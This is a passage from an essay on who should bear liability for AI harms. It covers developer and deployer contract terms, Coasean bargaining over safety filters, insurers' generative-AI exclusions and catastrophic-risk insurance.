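The same reasoning applies to two AI companies. Suppose the wellbeing app causes $100,000 of expected harm a year. The app company could prevent all of it with a $20,000 crisis filter, and the developer could prevent it by training a special version of the model for $60,000. If the app company is liable, it installs the filter. If the developer is liable, it would rather pay the app company $40,000 to install the filter than spend $60,000 on training. The developer saves $20,000, and the app company makes $20,000 on the deal. Users get the same filter under either rule, and the law changes only how much money each company ends up with.

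In practice, the two companies would have to pay to negotiate the bargain and check on the filter. If that costs more than the $40,000 the bargain saves them together, they won't make it, and the developer will train the special version and spend $40,000 more than necessary. If the law had made the app company liable from the start, they wouldn't have needed a bargain. Wentworth concludes, as a loose rule, that liability should usually fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which is close to Calabresi's answer.

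Wentworth thinks the cheapest cost avoider will usually be the manufacturer, even when someone misuses the product. His example is a plane, possibly the B-52, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until a small rubber wheel was added to the landing-gear lever. Being careful takes a pilot little effort on any one landing, but over enough landings somebody will pull the wrong lever. Wentworth would make AI companies pay for hallucinations and deepfakes on the same grounds.

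One commenter on the essay objected that deepfakes are different because a person who intends harm will look for a way around the design, and could prevent the harm at no cost by choosing not to cause it. Another noted that the victim can sometimes take the cheapest precaution, since locking up an heirloom is easier than making a backpack that can't carry a stolen one.

Wentworth considers makers and users, with no deployer in between. To a user in distress, the app company is the designer. But the app company is also a user of the developer's model. Thousands of businesses rent the same model, and some will forget to include a crisis filter, much as some pilots pulled the wrong lever. The developer could turn one on by default.

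### What the standard terms provide

A small business that pays to use a model usually accepts the developer's terms with a click. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies the model "as is". The customer must decide whether the outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them, and must warn its own users to check facts independently. The terms cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence and strict product liability, and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses.

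Anthropic promises to defend its customers and pay any judgment against them, without a cap, if someone claims that their authorised use of the model infringes intellectual property. It makes no such promise for injuries. The customer must cover claims related to its own or its users' inputs, or to uses that break Anthropic's policies. A suicidal user's message is an input, so Anthropic could argue that the customer must cover his family's claim.

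OpenAI asked more of its customers in the May 2025 version of its services agreement, which it has since replaced. OpenAI also covered customers for intellectual-property claims and capped most other liability at 12 months' payments, but customers had to cover any third party's claim related to an application they had built. The cap didn't apply to that promise or to either side's gross negligence.

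Suppose the family wins $2 million, a court holds the app company and the developer each liable for the whole sum, and the app company paid the developer $30,000 last year. Under terms like OpenAI's, if courts enforce them as written, the companies would end up paying roughly this:

| | Developer pays | App company pays |
|---|---|---|
| The family collects from the app company | $30,000 at most | At least $1.97m |
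| The family collects from the developer, and the app company can repay it | $0 | $2m |
| The app company has only $100,000 | $1.9m | $100,000 |

The family's choice of defendant hardly affects who ends up paying, as long as the app company has money. The contract requires the app company to pay whether the fault lay in its own system prompt or in the model's training. Colorado limits such contract terms, but only for discrimination.

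OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) continue the pattern by making users of its agent features responsible for what the agents do. They also state that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, although the company sells ChatGPT for Healthcare. Users of that product must always verify what it tells them. If a clinic relies on a bad answer, OpenAI can cite both the disclaimer and the duty to verify. These would be a stronger defence for an error that a doctor can easily spot than for one buried in a long medical history.

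One clause in OpenAI's terms is a better model. OpenAI won't cover a copyright claim if the customer ignored or switched off the relevant citation, filtering or safety features, so the customer has a financial reason to leave them on. A developer could offer app companies similar cover for injuries if they keep a crisis filter running. The two would then have something like Coase's bargain without having to negotiate it.

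### Why the clinics don't buy a safer model

Coase would expect customers to get around bad contract terms by paying for what they need. In the earlier example, 500 clinics use an AI that leaves important test results out of its summaries. The clinics' own checks barely help, but $2 million of work by the developer would save each clinic $50,000 a year in expected harm. If a contract puts the whole loss on the clinics, they ought to pay the developer $4,000 each to do the work.

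No clinic would pay $2 million alone to save itself $50,000, and each would prefer to let the other 499 pay, because the training improves the model for everyone. The developer could solve this without any negotiation by doing the training itself and raising its price by $10,000 per clinic. It would earn $3 million more, and each clinic would still be $40,000 better off.

But the clinics would have to believe that the new version was safer. De Chiara and colleagues found that a developer which isn't liable spends nothing on accuracy if its customers can't observe it. Standard contract terms give customers little assurance. Anthropic disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or complete. OpenAI's 2025 agreement promised that its services would match their documentation in all important respects, so an error rate published there might have become part of that promise, which would have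 made the figure more useful to the clinics but riskier for OpenAI to publish.

OpenAI also promised to tell customers about an update that "materially reduces the Services functionality". An airline that has tested its chatbot might not be told about a later update that keeps all the chatbot's functions but slightly changes how it handles refund questions.

Developers lack information about deployers too. A developer that pays an app company to run a crisis filter needs to know whether the filter is on. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use the model, which helps, but checking thousands of customers is expensive.

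### Bystanders and customers who can't pay

American law once relied much more on contracts to decide who pays for harm. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that reformers such as Traynor and Calabresi turned to tort partly because mass production had replaced negotiated deals with take-it-or-leave-it terms. He regrets how far courts went in overriding contracts and would like to revive them for AI, with AI systems negotiating the terms. A florist using an agent for routine work might get generous cover from the developer, while a hospital would bear more of its own risk. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims.

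AI could deal with one of Coase's difficulties by making negotiation cheap, and Ball proposes to reduce another by requiring developers to publish basic information about their models' reliability. Critics replied that he skipped the hardest cases. The freight company whose database the agent broke into has no contract with the developer or the furniture retailer. It never agreed to bear the loss, and what it would accept in a negotiation depends on whether it could sue without a contract. Ball answered that contracts can include payments to third parties and that people worried about AI safety focus too much on bystanders.

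The developer and the retailer have no reason to promise in their contract to pay the freight company unless the law would otherwise make one of them pay. Coase's argument has the same limit. Two companies that bargain freely will choose the arrangement that costs *them* least, and they will count harm to a stranger only if one of them is liable for it. In the wellbeing example, if neither company were liable, neither would pay $20,000 for a filter to prevent $100,000 of harm to the users, except to protect its reputation.

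The same thing happens if the law puts all the liability on a company that can't pay. An app company with $5,000 in assets would rather risk losing that than spend $20,000 on a filter, and a developer that isn't liable won't pay for it either.

In the comments on his essay, Wentworth suggests that when someone does harm deliberately, the manufacturer pay the victims first and then sue the culprit. The manufacturer would bear only what the culprit couldn't pay. That could be a large sum if, for example, a gunman owed his victims far more than he had, so the manufacturer would have a reason to find out who its customers are. Applied to careless deployers, this rule would work much like joint and several liability. The developer of a hosted model could, for example, require its customers to show proof of insurance.

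### What insurers will cover

Proof of insurance may become hard to get. Traynor argued that manufacturers should pay partly because they could insure against the risk. Until recently, many businesses probably had some cover for AI accidents because their ordinary liability policies didn't exclude them. Insurers call this "silent" cover.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced a generative-AI exclusion for general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions. The first removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes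 cover for bodily injury and property damage, but only from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

Insurers don't have to adopt the exclusions, but those that do could exclude a great deal. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes any machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". The wellbeing app, an airline's chatbot and the clinics' note summariser would all meet that definition. The clinics might still have cover under their separate malpractice policies.

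The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies even to a business that fails to notice that someone else's content is AI-generated.

Nobody yet knows how common these exclusions are, though according to Insurance News, this year's renewals should give the first real indication. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO wording. She expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead, since a business that uses AI everywhere won't want a policy that excludes it. Fenwick expects AI insurance to follow the path of cyber insurance, where insurers first excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover. Some insurers already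 cover AI expressly, though more exclude it.

Insurers have reasons to be nervous about covering AI. The economics site EconoFact notes that they lack reliable data on AI incidents from which to predict losses. Hyperdimensional makes the same point about new products in general, and adds that malpractice premiums rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, after courts had expanded liability.

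Another difficulty is that AI accidents may all happen at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the clinics' accidents are independent, its chance of paying more than $20 million in a year is well below 1%. If instead all the clinics use the same model, and once in a hundred years a bad update causes a $1 million loss at every one of them, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year on average, but it owes $1 billion in the bad year.

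This weakens Traynor's loss-spreading argument for both developers and deployers. A developer's customers work in many trades, but they all depend on a few models. An insurer that covers only deployers faces the same danger if most of them rent their models from the same developer.

For ordinary accidents, the company best placed to prevent the harm is therefore not always the one best able to insure against it. The app company can install the crisis filter for $20,000 but may soon be unable to afford insurance, while a large developer can pay a $2 million claim out of its revenue. Insurers that exclude AI also have no reason to check on the app company's safeguards. If they covered it, they could demand a crisis filter and charge less if the filter worked.

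Under joint and several liability, a court could still assign the app company the share of the final loss that reflects its missing filter. The developer would in effect be insuring the family against the app company's bankruptcy, and would charge its customers for that insurance, ideally charging more to those without a filter.

### Losses too large for anyone

Even the largest developers have found their insurance inadequate. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported in October that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. One source said the real figure was much lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in the lawsuits against it. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could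 be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Those are losses a rich company can survive. In the same filing, made for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. It also said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in such a document, so the warning isn't a forecast. But it shows that Anthropic isn't counting on insurance to pay for the worst cases.

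Limited funds also weaken the incentive to prevent a disaster. In the earlier example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $100 million. A developer that could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt faces an expected cost of only $10 million. A $20 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the developer only $5 million, so the developer has no financial reason to take it. An insurer whose policy is capped at $300 million has an expected loss of $30,000, too little to justify a careful inspection.

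Holding the deployer liable instead of the developer doesn't help here, because the deployer usually has even less money. Joint and several liability doesn't help much either, since a furniture retailer's assets add little to the developer's.

Weil's extra damages for near misses would make developers pay while they still can. Wentworth generally opposes punitive damages, because a company that must pay far more than the harm it caused may drop a worthwhile product. But he allows a possible exception where damage is common and few victims make a claim, since ordinary damages would then be too low. Catastrophes are rare, but ordinary damages would be too low for them as well, because victims could never collect most of what a developer owed them. A large developer could, however, pay a $105 million award for a near miss.

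Ball suggests that collective insurance may eventually cover catastrophic AI risks, as a federally supported scheme does for nuclear power. A shared fund could pay more victims than any one developer. But if all developers paid the same premium, each would have less incentive to be careful, so someone would have to inspect their models and charge the riskier developers more.
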